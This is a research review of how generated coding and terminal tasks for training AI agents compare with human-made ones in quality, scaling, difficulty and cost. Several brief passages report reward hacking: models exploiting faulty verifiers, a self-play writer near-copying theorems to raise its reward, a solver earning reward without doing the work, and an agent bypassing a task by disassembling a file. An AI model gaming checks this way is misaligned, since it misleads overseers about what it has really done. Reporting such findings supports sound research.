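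Endless Terminals (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) has about 3,300 terminal tasks that a language model also wrote from scratch, according to *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Shen and colleagues instead start from material that people have already tested, including questions with accepted or highly rated answers from Stack Overflow and a similar site about Unix and Linux, data science notebooks from the website Kaggle, and a set of commands written by experts.

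One of their source questions asks how to convert a line of text into a date in Java. A related question asks why a program prints February instead of January. The answer is that Java's calendar numbers January as month 0. From these, an agent drafted a task about a program that counts events per month. The program crashes when it reads a date, and fixing the crash can still leave the monthly counts wrong. A second agent turns the draft into a container, instructions, tests and a reference solution. The tests must all fail in the untouched container and all pass after the reference solution runs.

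These checks can't find a test that requires something the instructions never mention, because the same agent wrote the test and the solution and made the same assumption in both. Shen and colleagues therefore have a judge read the logs of every task on which all attempts failed. They discarded 94 tasks, about 2% of the total, whose failures the judge attributed to the task design. This check would miss a flawed task that some attempts passed by luck.

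Shen and colleagues also mutate their tasks according to how well the model they plan to train can do them. If that model passes a task more than half the time, a language model adds steps or special cases. If it passes less often but at least once, the new version keeps about the same difficulty but uses different tools or a different setting. If it never passes the task but passes some of the tests, the new version is simpler. Simplifying tasks worked best, raising the model's median share of tests passed from 6% to 38%. On the tasks meant to be harder, that share fell from 83% to 69%. Every mutated task still has a right answer, so this process can change a task's difficulty but doesn't make it open-ended.

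### Short tasks, mostly pass or fail

Hu and colleagues compared several of these collections with their own, Tev, by having Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash attempt the tasks. The table also includes TMAX-15K, another set of terminal tasks. The last column gives the share of tasks the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Collection | Tasks | Median minutes per attempt | Scoring | Pass rate | Solved in eight attempts |
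|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 50,100 | 2.0 | pass or fail | 47% | 52% |
| TMAX-15K | 14,600 | 1.3 | pass or fail | 74% | 80% |
| SETA | 4,500 | 1.2 | share of tests passed | 80% | 88% |
| Endless Terminals | 3,300 | 0.5 | pass or fail | 83% | 89% |
| CLI-Gym | 1,700 | 1.9 | pass or fail | 69% | 74% |
| Tev | 1,170 | 12.4 | progress and pass or fail | 29% | 40% |

A typical attempt takes two minutes or less, except in Tev. Only SETA and Tev give credit for unfinished work, and neither rewards one complete solution more than another.

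The last two columns show a further problem. If the model had a 47% chance of solving every SWE-smith task on each attempt, it would solve more than 99% of them at least once in eight attempts. It solved only 52% and failed the rest every time, so the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. On the tasks it solved at least once, it passed about 90% of attempts. The same calculation gives a pass rate of about 90% or more for TMAX-15K, SETA, Endless Terminals and CLI-Gym, and about 73% for Tev.

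Training with GRPO on pass-or-fail rewards needs groups with both successes and failures, so a model as strong as Gemini 3.6 Flash would learn little from most of these tasks. Weaker models can learn from more of them. When Shen and colleagues trained on SETA, 49% of the tasks produced useful differences in reward under pass-or-fail scoring, and 86% did when the reward was the share of tests passed. These collections will become less useful as models improve, and SETA's mutation step is one way to replace tasks that have become too easy.

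The table doesn't show why the model never solved so many SWE-smith tasks. Some may be too hard, and others may have issue descriptions that omit something the tests require. The comparison doesn't include CodeMidas, R2E-Gym or SWE-Playground. CodeMidas tasks have a median solution of 142 lines, so they probably take much longer than SWE-smith tasks.

### Training the same model on both

Testing whether generated tasks train as well as human-made ones requires training copies of one model on each and changing nothing else. Yang and colleagues came close in an experiment on SWE-smith. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 1,000 tasks of each of four types. For each type, they then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion weights, to imitate 507 successful attempts. The tasks made by undoing pull requests stand in for human-made tasks, since human developers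 wrote the original changes. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs.

| How the bug arose | Bugs fixed after training |
|---|---|
| A model undid a pull request | 9.2% (± 1.7) |
| A model rewrote a function | 8.8% (± 1.7) |
| A script changed the code | 8.6% (± 1.8) |
| A model inserted a bug on purpose | 5.7% (± 1.5) |

The first three are indistinguishable, since 0.4 percentage points is two bugs out of 500. This is the best evidence that generated software tasks can match tasks from real development, and even a script that uses no language model was good enough. Deliberate bugs did clearly worse. They were also the most numerous, at 36% of SWE-smith, so the least useful tasks may make up a large share of a generated collection.

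Yang and colleagues also tested the wording of the issues, using 600 undone pull requests. Training on issues written by a language model gave 7.7%, compared with 7.8% for the original human issues. A fixed template with no details gave 6.4%, and giving the agent a failing test instead of an issue gave 7.3%. These differences are all within the margin of error.

This result has three caveats. The stand-in for human tasks was itself partly generated, because a model reversed each change in newer code and wrote the issue for it. The test also favoured real changes, since SWE-bench comes from real pull requests, although this makes the close result for generated bugs more impressive. The trained models fixed fewer than one bug in ten. At that level, a model may mostly learn to find files, run tests and submit a valid change, which it could learn from almost any bug.

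In another comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a larger model, with 32 billion weights, on 500 successful attempts at SWE-smith tasks. It fixed 28.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A model of the same size trained on 491 successful attempts at tasks from SWE-Gym, a 2024 collection of real issues, fixed 20.6%. It is hard to say how much of the 7.6-point gap comes from the tasks. The two studies used the same kinds of expert model for the solutions but different agent systems, meaning the software that lets a model read files and run commands. The agent system can make a large difference. Yang and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 53.0% with OpenHands, the system used for SWE-Gym, and at 33.6% with SWE-agent, the one they used.

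### Four collections compared

Zhu and colleagues gathered results for copies of the same 32-billion-parameter model trained on four collections. They tested the copies on fixing bugs, writing a test that exposes a reported bug (SWT-Bench), and writing a whole software library (Commit-0).

| Training tasks | Solutions imitated | Fixing bugs | Writing tests | Building libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
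| None | 0 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| SWE-Gym (real issues) | 491 | 20.6% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| R2E-Gym (commits, with written-back requests) | about 3,300 | 34.4% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| SWE-smith (mostly inserted bugs) | about 5,000 | 40.2% | 13.8% | 7.5% |
| SWE-Playground (from scratch) | 704 | 31.2% | 18.1% | 10.4% |

Training on SWE-Gym's real issues gave the lowest bug-fixing score, but SWE-Gym also had the fewest solutions to imitate, about a tenth as many as SWE-smith. The solutions came from different studies, so probably from different expert models, and the agent systems differed too. The table therefore compares four published recipes that differ in more than the origin of their tasks.

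The results for two smaller models were closer. Zhu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on only the 213 SWE-Playground solutions in which an agent fixed a bug, and it fixed 11.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The model trained on 491 solutions to SWE-Gym's real issues fixed 10.6%. Both sets came from the OpenHands agent system. SWE-Playground's solutions were about twice as long on average, so the total amount of text was probably similar. This suggests that bugs in invented projects are about as useful for training as real ones.

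In the test-writing column, scores for the models trained on SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym fell from 9.4% to 3.3%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to training on too narrow a range of tasks. That can't be the full explanation, because the SWE-smith model also trained only on fixing bugs and it improved, though it had more solutions to learn from and used a different agent system. Still, the model trained on SWE-Playground, whose tasks included writing tests, did best.

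In all these experiments, the model imitated a stronger model's successful attempts, without reinforcement learning. Bad tasks do less harm in imitation. If the tests contradict the instructions, the stronger model fails, and the task never enters the training set. In reinforcement learning, the model can learn to exploit a faulty verifier. He et al. did use reinforcement learning, and found that generated problems trained a smaller model about as well as human-made ones and a larger model better, but their problems were self-contained.

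The "human-made" tasks in these software experiments come from real issues and commits, which people wrote while working on their own projects, not to teach a model. They don't include tasks that experts write for training, which companies also buy. Reflection AI describes those it bought as high in quality and difficulty but expensive. It has also generated tasks, so it could train one copy of a model on bought tasks and another on the same number of generated ones, and publish the result.

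### Gains without a comparison

Other studies compare a trained model only with its untrained version. Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on the CodeMidas tasks with GRPO, and its scores rose on all five benchmarks they tested. The share of tasks it solved on DeepSWE, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. On ProgramBench, which asks for entire programs, the share of tasks where it passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. Its pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 63.7% to 72.2%, although the training tasks were about features in codebases.

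Gains this large and varied show that the tasks are useful, but not that 5,545 real pull requests would have done less. Ye and colleagues' training runs include no set of mined pull requests, and MiMo-V2.5 might have improved as much on any well-checked set of the same size. The runs do show that checking matters, because a random 3,000 of the checked tasks beat about 8,000 unchecked ones.

The SETA results have a similar gap. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 560 of their tasks, and its average pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. The best run reached 12%, the figure in their abstract. A model of the same size trained on Endless Terminals scored 6.7%. Starting from real questions may explain SETA's higher score, but so may differences in training, since the Endless Terminals model learned by imitation first and the two teams used different training methods. Nemotron-Terminal-8B,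 which imitated more than 254,000 recorded solutions and had no reinforcement learning, scored 13.0%.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model, rose only from 40% to 43% after training on SETA, with a margin of 2.5 points. Stronger models already solve many of these short tasks, so they have less to learn from them.

### What companies mix

The companies that have described their training tasks use both generated and human-derived ones. The Qwen team took four public collections, including SWE-smith, and inserted new bugs into the projects in them to make about 800,000 tasks in at least nine programming languages, sixteen times as many as SWE-smith has. It also built tasks from real pull requests but doesn't say how many.

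Much of the generated material went into an earlier stage, where Qwen3-Coder-Next learned to imitate a larger model's solutions. The team warns that too much synthetic data at that stage can make a model specialized and its answers less varied, so it tried to use only as much as it needed. It describes its reinforcement learning tasks as real-world software work, drawn from public collections and its own repository environments. Because those environments include both mined and generated tasks, readers can't tell how many of the 800,000 were used for reinforcement learning.

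For *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University built more than 10,000 software tasks from real issues and the pull requests that resolved them, covering thousands of repositories and nine languages. Their terminal tasks are mostly generated. In one method, a model expands real seed tasks into many drafts, which agents then build and correct. In another, an agent writes a task from web pages about code and revises it until it passes an automatic check. The split makes sense because software projects leave a public record of problems and fixes, while terminal work leaves almost none.

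Reflection AI had the widest mixture of tasks. It collected several million across all subjects, including mathematics and science, and kept nearly one million. For software, it combined changes from repositories, features that its agents had removed, tasks from vendors, and seven public collections, including SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. It rejected the public terminal tasks as too low in quality and used its own and vendors' instead. Public tasks helped early in development but needed heavy filtering once Beam was strong.

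Reflection AI concluded that only its own pipelines gave it enough tasks of the right quality and difficulty, but those pipelines needed many repairs. In one batch, an agent was supposed to work out what a program did by using it, but could take apart the program's file instead. The company publishes a map of 12,000 tasks from repositories and 1,500 generated feature tasks, and says it trained on a mix with different proportions.

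These mixtures show what large developers found practical, but they don't show that each generated task is as good as a human-made one. A company that needs hundreds of thousands of tasks will use generated ones even if a model learns a little less from each.

### Why mutation hasn't reached whole repositories

FrontierSmith can mutate a contest problem by changing a page of text, then writing test inputs and a scorer. A task built from a repository also requires a working copy of the project that behaves the same way every time. Reflection AI has an agent read the project's lists of libraries and build instructions, install everything, and write a verifier, correcting the installation and the verifier until both work. The company then rechecks the result under the memory and network limits used in training.

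A task's instruction, starting state and scorer also have to agree. An instruction to sort a spreadsheet is useless unless the spreadsheet exists and a scorer can tell whether its rows are in order. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses two agents to generate tasks for other agents that operate desktop programs and websites. One builds the starting and finished states, and the other writes the scorer without seeing how the first built them. They repeat the work until the scorer can tell the two states apart. The method has produced 32,112 tasks.

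Nearly every pipeline here relies on a check like this, in which the scorer must reject the unfinished state and accept the finished one. An open-ended task has no finished state, so a scorer that accepts the best solution so far could still rank the next one wrongly, and nothing in the repository would reveal the error. SWE-Playground avoids this problem by prompting the model to define exact formats and success criteria, so that its projects do not become open-ended.

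Some of the missing parts do exist. Suppose the seed is a library that reads data files, and the mutation changes the goal from reading them correctly to reading them as fast as possible. The current code is a natural baseline, and the existing tests can check that a faster version still works. But running time varies from one run to the next, so the scorer would have to measure something steadier, such as the number of instructions the processor executes. The tests would also have to catch more than the honest mistakes developers wrote them for, because an agent rewarded for speed has a reason to drop whatever they don't cover.

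FrontierSmith's filter would also be slower to run, because producing each of the ten solutions it compares would take a full session in which an agent explores the code, makes changes and runs tests. It is harder to judge whether two solutions share a core idea when the changes are spread across many files.

Mang and colleagues built the open-ended tasks in FrontierCS 2 from real codebases but relied on published research to set the standard. Starting from CodeMidas might take less work, because its tasks come with the original code for the missing feature, which can give the correct output for any new input. A scorer could check a submission against that code on new inputs, then measure how much faster it runs or how much less memory it uses. This would work only where the correct output is fixed and the time or memory needed to produce it can vary, which excludes scheduling, packing and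 other problems where answers vary in quality.

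## Is it better to generate more tasks, harder tasks or more varied ones?

A developer who can generate tasks, as Xiaomi does with CodeMidas, still has to decide how many to make, how hard to make them and how much to vary them. The simplest expectation is that the score rises with the logarithm of the task count, so going from 1,000 tasks to 2,000 would add as many points as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

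Ye and colleagues trained copies of MiMo-V2.5 on random subsets of their checked tasks, on all 5,545, and on about 8,000 tasks that had not been cleaned, checked by execution or filtered. The table shows pass rates on DeepSWE and on 200 CodeMidas tasks kept out of training.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Held-out CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 checked | 17.57% | 41.30% |
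| 3,000 checked | 19.05% | 43.22% |
| 5,545 checked | 21.70% | 44.73% |
| About 8,000 unchecked | 17.11% | 40.24% |

The first 1,000 tasks produced about two thirds of the full gain on both tests. After that, scores rose faster than logarithmically with the number of tasks. On DeepSWE, tripling the set to 3,000 added 1.48 points, and expanding it to 5,545, less than a doubling, added another 2.65.

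The 2.65-point difference between the two larger sets is probably mostly chance. The learning curves cover 70 training steps with a batch size of 32. If that means 32 tasks per step, a whole run draws 2,240 tasks, so neither set had to repeat a task and the choice between them should have made little difference. The 1.48-point gain from tripling the set is even smaller, so it may be chance too. The comparison with unchecked tasks is more useful, because training on 8,000 of them gave no better results on either test than training on 1,000 checked ones.

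Training runs often use only a fraction of the tasks a pipeline can make. In *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates business tasks for agents, a reinforcement learning run used 3,200 of the 43,300 available tasks. Because the system drew them from a shuffled list, they still covered more than half of the 4,326 simulated business settings.

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, found that adding more problems of the same kind soon stopped helping. They trained Qwen3-8B on either 25,000 or 81,000 real contest problems, with three random seeds each, and both sets of scores levelled off early. With the same amount of training, the 25,000 real problems plus 20,000 generated ones led to better scores than the 81,000 real problems on most coding measures. The generated problems started from random snippets of public code,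 so they covered subjects that are rare in contest problems.

### A scaling law for tool use

The largest study of variety comes from Apple. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) generated 458,752 tasks for agents that operate software by calling its functions, or tools, and trained 849 models on different selections of the tasks.

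In their pipeline, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes 64 imaginary apps, such as a shop or a music player. For each app it lists what a user can do, designs a database, and writes functions that read or change the data (a median of 144 per app). To make a task, it picks a few of the app's features and writes a request, such as buying a red mug. It also writes a starting database, a solution program, and a verifier that inspects the database afterwards. The pipeline keeps the task only if the verifier rejects the starting database and accepts the database that results from running the solution.

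The researchers could set four quantities:

- $A$, the number of apps
- $T$, the number of different requests per app
- $S$, the number of starting databases for each request
- $D$, the number of batches of data in each database, where the first batch holds what the task needs and the rest are distractions, such as similar products

The number of tasks is $N = A \cdot T \cdot S$. Adding distractions makes each task more complicated without adding to the count.

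Another model, GLM-5.2, attempted each task up to four times, and its first success became a training example. Szot and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to imitate these examples, then tested them on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps, and on four new apps of their own. They combined the results into a score where 0 matches the model before this training and 1 matches the best model in the study.

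The best amount of variety grew with the number of tasks. For the 9B model, 8 apps beat any larger number when there were 64 to 512 tasks, but from 4,096 tasks on, 64 apps were clearly best. One database per request was best up to 512 tasks, two up to 4,096, and four beyond that. Extra distractions also helped most when there were many tasks. Even 1,024 requests per app used only about half of a typical app's functions, so the sets with few apps hadn't run out of material.

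Szot and colleagues fitted one formula to these results:

$$\hat P = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2 (A \cdot S \cdot D)\big) \cdot \sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The first factor is a ceiling on the score. The constant $c_0$ sets where the ceiling starts, and $c_A$ sets how much it rises each time the number of apps, databases or distractions doubles. The second factor is the share of that ceiling the model reaches. More requests per app increase this share but don't raise the ceiling. The rate of increase depends on $b_0$ and $b_T$, and $\nu$ adjusts the shape of the curve.

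For the 9B model, the fitted values are $c_0 = -0.25$, $c_A = 0.236$, $b_0 = -0.41$, $b_T = 0.495$ and $\nu = 1.46$. With one database per request and $D = 2$, they give these scores:

| Starting point | Score | With twice the requests per app | With twice the apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 apps, 8 requests each | 0.434 | 0.506 | 0.467 |
| 32 apps, 1,024 requests each | 0.751 | 0.755 | 0.790 |

Adding requests and adding apps each double the number of tasks. In the small set, extra requests help about twice as much as extra apps. In the large set, extra apps help about nine times as much as extra requests, because the model has already reached 98% of its ceiling.

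The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to the three quarters of runs that used the least computing, then predicting the rest. The average error was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. But the fitted constants differ a lot between model sizes ($\nu$ is 20 for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest), so a developer couldn't reuse them for a new model. The formula also treats doubling the apps, the databases or the distractions as equally useful, so it can't show which matters most.

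With the number of tasks fixed, more variety raised test scores modestly. Szot and colleagues compared two sets of 32,768 tasks. One had 32 apps with 1,024 requests each, and the more varied one had 64 apps with 128 requests each, four databases per request and more distractions. The varied set gave better results for every model size on every test, by an average of 2.5 points on the three outside benchmarks. A larger training budget helped much more. Training for four passes on the whole collection, which has 14 times as many tasks, raised the 9B model's score on AppWorld's harder problems from 56.2% to 77.0%.

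### Does variety also help in reinforcement learning?

The 849 models learned by imitation, where each new task brings one new example to copy. In reinforcement learning, a model can attempt the same task dozens of times and learn something different each time, so the trade-off may differ.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on 64 variants of one "world" (a code repository, app or website) with reinforcement learning on eight variants of each of eight worlds, keeping computing and the number of environments fixed. Success on software tasks from unfamiliar repositories was 18.0% with one world and 26.1% with eight. Changing only the content within a fixed structure, for example by using a new random seed, did little. Szot and colleagues found that new databases did help, perhaps because a new database changes what an agent has to search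 for, while a new seed often doesn't.

Sancaktar and colleagues compared training on one kind of task with training on four. One copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 20,000 problems that asked for a program matching some examples. Another trained on 5,000 of those and 5,000 each of three other kinds, which asked the model to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or find an input that breaks a test. The copy trained on the mixed set did better on maths, which neither copy had trained on. On new contest problems, it did slightly worse with one attempt and better with ten.

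*BehaviorPilot* (2026) reports a case where adding simulated environments didn't help much. With the total held at 4,000 training examples, going from 100 to 400 environments raised the average score on one tool-use benchmark from 42.4 to 43.4 and lowered it on another from 22.6 to 20.5. Quadrupling the tasks as well brought the scores to 45.6 and 24.3. But when the generator targeted specific behaviours that agents need, the scores reached 48.5 and 44.8 with only 100 environments and 4,000 tasks. Adding environments may add little variety if they all call for the same few behaviours.

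### How hard should a task be?

If a model solves a pass-or-fail task with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight attempts has the mix of passes and failures that GRPO needs is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. This is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 90% when $p$ is 0.25 or 0.75, and 57% when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9. Any solve rate near 50% works well, so there is little reason to aim for exactly 50%.

Sancaktar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on 3,036 easy, medium or hard problems, again with three seeds each. GPT-OSS-120B had solved the easy ones in 81–91% of its attempts, the medium ones in 41–59% and the hard ones in 5–16%. The easy problems gave the fastest early progress, but the medium ones did as well or better in the end, especially on harder test problems. In coding, the hard problems were slow to produce any gain because the model rarely earned a reward. The "medium" problems were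 probably hard for Qwen3-8B, since GPT-OSS-120B is a larger model.

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates terminal tasks, has the model it is training attempt each seed task and averages the rewards to get a pass rate $\hat p$. The system can then make the seed harder, make it easier, or change it while keeping its difficulty about the same. Each of these changes can stay with the seed's own skills (in-depth) or move to neighbouring ones (in-breadth), which makes six options.

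The system assumes that an in-depth change moves the pass rate by 25 percentage points and an in-breadth change by 65% of that, about 16 points. It scores the predicted rate $\tilde p$ by its distance from one half:

$$F = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tilde p - 0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right)$$

For a seed that the model solves 90% of the time, the options score as follows.

| Change | Predicted pass rate | Score |
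|---|---|---|
| Harder, in-depth | 65% | 0.75 |
| Harder, in-breadth | 74% | 0.49 |
| Different, same difficulty | 90% | 0.14 |
| Easier, either way | 100% | 0.04 |

The system picks the first option and prompts a language model to add constraints or special cases. The model rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and container together, and the system accepts the result if the reference solution passes the tests.

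Wu and colleagues use an optimization program to choose how to mutate each seed, but since each seed gets only one option, the program mostly picks the one with the highest score. A simple rule would do nearly the same, making a seed harder if its pass rate is above about 58%, easier if it is below about 42%, and otherwise just different.

The system may not often have produced tasks with a solve rate close to 50%. A seed that the model always or never solves can score at most 0.46, because one change moves the predicted solve rate only to 75% or 25%. The 100 choices in the main run scored about 0.5 on average, which suggests that most of the seeds were near one of those extremes. The predicted rates are also guesses, since the system doesn't run the model on the finished task before accepting it.

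Wu and colleagues compared methods by generating 100 tasks with each and training a copy of Qwen3.5-35B on each set with GRPO. Few-shot prompting asks for a close variant of the seed, and Self-Instruct asks for a related task in the same field. Evol-Instruct always adds depth or breadth.

| Training tasks | tb-core | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
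| Few-shot | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

Envs-FORGE came first on all three benchmarks, but Wu and colleagues report a single score for each method, with no repeated runs or error bars. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so Envs-FORGE's 2.1-point lead there is about two tasks. Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct also rank in opposite orders on the two terminal benchmarks, which suggests that gaps of one or two points don't mean much. The evidence is stronger that training on just 100 generated tasks helped. Models with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights also improved on tb-core, by 6.8 to 8.1 points, although Wu and colleagues compared those only with their untrained versions. Matching task difficulty to the model may add a little more.

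### Tasks that keep up with the model

As a model improves, medium tasks become easy for it. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *FrogNano* by making new tasks after each round of training. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on about 1,500 generated software tasks in five rounds.

In each round, a language model studies a snapshot of a real project and writes a problem, a fix and hidden tests. The current version of the small model then attempts the problem several times, with a target pass rate of 50% in the first four rounds. If the task is too easy or too hard, the system revises it and tests it again, so it measures the effect of each change instead of guessing it as Envs-FORGE does.

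In one example, the wording of the problem changed but the code, fix and tests stayed the same. One version didn't specify whether an interval included its endpoints, and the small model never solved it. Another named the faulty part of the program and quoted the error message, and the model always solved it. A third spelled out the rules without pointing to the fault. The model solved it half the time, so that version was used for training. Even a more skilled model couldn't have reliably guessed the rule missing from the first version. A pass rate alone doesn't show whether a task is vague or hard, as the fog-bank problem in DéjàQ also showed.

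The share of SWE-bench Verified bugs that the model fixed rose from 39.4% to 49.1% in the first round, and then to 53.1%, 56.7%, 59.1% and 61.5%. Kim and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on about 300 real tasks, chosen to be equally difficult, and it reached 48.0% after one round. Generated and real tasks of equal difficulty were again about equally useful.

Each round had 200 updates of 32 tasks, so the model practised each of its 300 tasks about 21 times, compared with four times per problem for He and colleagues' models. This shows that a few hundred well-chosen tasks can support a lot of training.

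When the team first tried a fifth round with the original method, the gains were weaker. They switched to a stronger task-writing model and lowered the target solve rate, accepting any task the small model solved at least once but no more than half the time. The new tasks were also more varied. Bug fixes fell from 85% of the tasks in the first round to 41% in the fifth, replaced by new features, restructuring and speed improvements. Because all three things changed at once, nobody can tell whether harder tasks, more varied tasks or the stronger task-writing model kept the small model improving. The team also used SWE-bench Verified to choose which version of the model to keep, so the final score is probably a little high.

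### When the model writes its own tasks

In self-play, a model writes tasks and learns to solve them at the same time. The writer (or "teacher") usually earns a reward for tasks that the solver passes only some of the time, so in principle the tasks get harder as the solver improves. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, trains this way on short Python programs with almost no human-made data.

A task can be difficult without being useful, however. Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, therefore start from 146 real contest problems that the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, couldn't solve in 100 tries even after ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher reads one of them and writes an easier version, which the system keeps only if the solver passes it 30% to 70% of the time. If $p$ is that pass rate, the teacher's reward is

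$$r = [4p(1-p)]^5$$

which is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.42 at 30% or 70%. Outside that range, the teacher loses half a point. Next it writes a harder version of the easy problem, without seeing the original, aiming for a pass rate of about 10%. For one contest problem about moving around a grid of magnets, the easier version asked for the largest open area in a maze, and the harder one added diagonal moves.

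The solver practises on both versions. After training, it solved 33.7% of new contest problems at least once in 20 tries, against 31.2% for Absolute Zero and 33.1% for reinforcement learning on real problems. Training on real problems did slightly better on a single try, at 18.9% to 18.3%. Combining the two methods gave the best results, 34.5% in 20 tries and 19.9% on a single try. Across three training runs, the solver solved 11 of the 146 original problems, though it often lost the ability to solve a problem later in training.

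Without a filter to reject near-copies of earlier tasks, some of Jana and colleagues' runs kept producing similar problems, and the results varied much more. They also found that the teacher often made problems harder just by adding constraints. Self-play usually stalls this way, according to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026). If the model that writes the problems is rewarded only for the pass rate, it learns to produce needlessly complicated problems that have the right pass rate but teach the solver nothing, so the solver stops improving.

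*CompassPlay* (2026) bases the writer's reward on a rough measure of each task's usefulness. It calculates the direction in which learning from a correct solution would push the model's weights. The closer this is to the direction in which a set of 32 maths problems would push them, the higher the reward. On coding tests, the solver averaged 58.4%, compared with 56.9% when the writer's reward depended on difficulty and 55.0% when only the solver learned. On maths tests, the three figures were 50.4%, 47.7% and 48.0%, so rewarding difficulty was no better there than leaving the writer untrained. The solver-only figures come from one run and the others from three.

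The new reward also had a loophole. In a version for proving theorems, the writer had access to the theorem its work would be compared with, and by the 75th round 96% of its eligible tasks were near-copies of the theorem they started from. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying.

Self-play can also stall. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports that with smaller models, the writer and solver often converge within a few rounds. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes how, if the solver has found a way to earn reward without doing the work, the writer can learn to supply more tasks where that works. This would be a serious risk for open-ended problems with generated verifiers, because a writer rewarded for its solver's scores might end up producing mostly tasks with faulty verifiers.

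### Choosing open-ended problems

None of these experiments used open-ended problems, which have no pass rate to aim for. A developer could use the average score instead, since Envs-FORGE accepts partial rewards, but that score would depend on the baseline solution. In the earlier example with FrontierSmith's formula, a simple greedy method scored 0.90 against a random baseline. If every rollout used that method, Envs-FORGE would treat 0.90 as a 90% pass rate and make the problem harder. Against a greedy baseline, the same rollouts would score 0, and Envs-FORGE would make the problem easier.

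A better substitute is how much the scores in a group differ, since GRPO learns from those differences. FrontierSmith already selects for differences between solutions, through idea divergence and the spread of scores, but it measures them on solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's programs may score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 on a problem where all of a small Qwen model's programs crash. Following FrogNano, He and colleagues could have the model in training attempt each problem eight times, drop or revise the problem if all the scores are the same, and repeat this as the model improves.

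Nobody has tested how the number of mutated open-ended problems affects training, because He and colleagues trained on only one set of 200. Their runs used eight problems per step for 100 steps, so they could have used at most 800 different problems, and generating thousands would have made no difference without longer training.

More varied tasks look like the better choice, although Li and colleagues found almost no gain from going beyond three kinds of NP-hard problem. FrontierSmith's problems come from many different seed problems, but they all require one program that reads an input and prints an answer. Results with other kinds of task suggest that adding a different format, such as tuning an existing program over several turns, would help more than adding another 200 problems in the same format. A small first test would be to train one copy of a model on 200 problems from 200 different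 seed problems and another on 200 problems from 20 seed problems, repeating each run with several random seeds.

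## What do generated tasks cost compared with human-made ones?

Adding a new kind of task is much cheaper for a developer if a pipeline writes it than if experts do. Human-made tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, while published costs for generated tasks range from about three cents to about $30. FrontierSmith's open-ended problems probably cost around $50 each, though He and colleagues give no figure. Developers also pay for the computing used to train on each task, and for a large model this can cost more than the task itself.

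### What experts charge

The best price data come from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. The interviewees worked at AI labs and companies that sell environments. Several said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A price of $20,000 was possible but rare, and applied to especially complex software tasks. Labs buy in bulk, with contracts often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive use of the tasks costs roughly four to five times as much.

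Some tasks also need simulated software, whereas a contest problem needs only a place to run code. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a replica website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a convincing copy of a program as complex as Slack. A replica can support hundreds of tasks, but even spread over 300 tasks, the Slack copy would add about $1,000 to the cost of each.

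In October 2026, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, $2,000 buys five hours of work, or less once the seller takes a share. Nobody has published the cost of an open-ended problem like those in FrontierCS, which a top contest programmer has to write and a second expert has to review.

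A high price doesn't guarantee quality. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important requirement, and one founder said checking for it takes many rounds of work. Managing experts was harder than finding them. Buyers have to make sure, for instance, that contractors aren't having a language model write the tasks, because the lab would then be paying human prices for generated work. One researcher complained that many replica websites were too buggy to use.

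### What a generated task costs

The software bugs in SWE-smith are the cheapest tasks with a published price. Yang and colleagues spent $1,360 on 50,137 tasks, or 2.7 cents each. Generating the bugs cost $1,000, installing the projects $160, and writing issue descriptions for about 10,000 of the bugs $200. Describing every bug, at their price of 2.54 cents per issue, would have raised the total to about $2,430, or 4.9 cents per task. One of the researchers also worked about 20 hours on the project, which would add $2,000 at $100 an hour.

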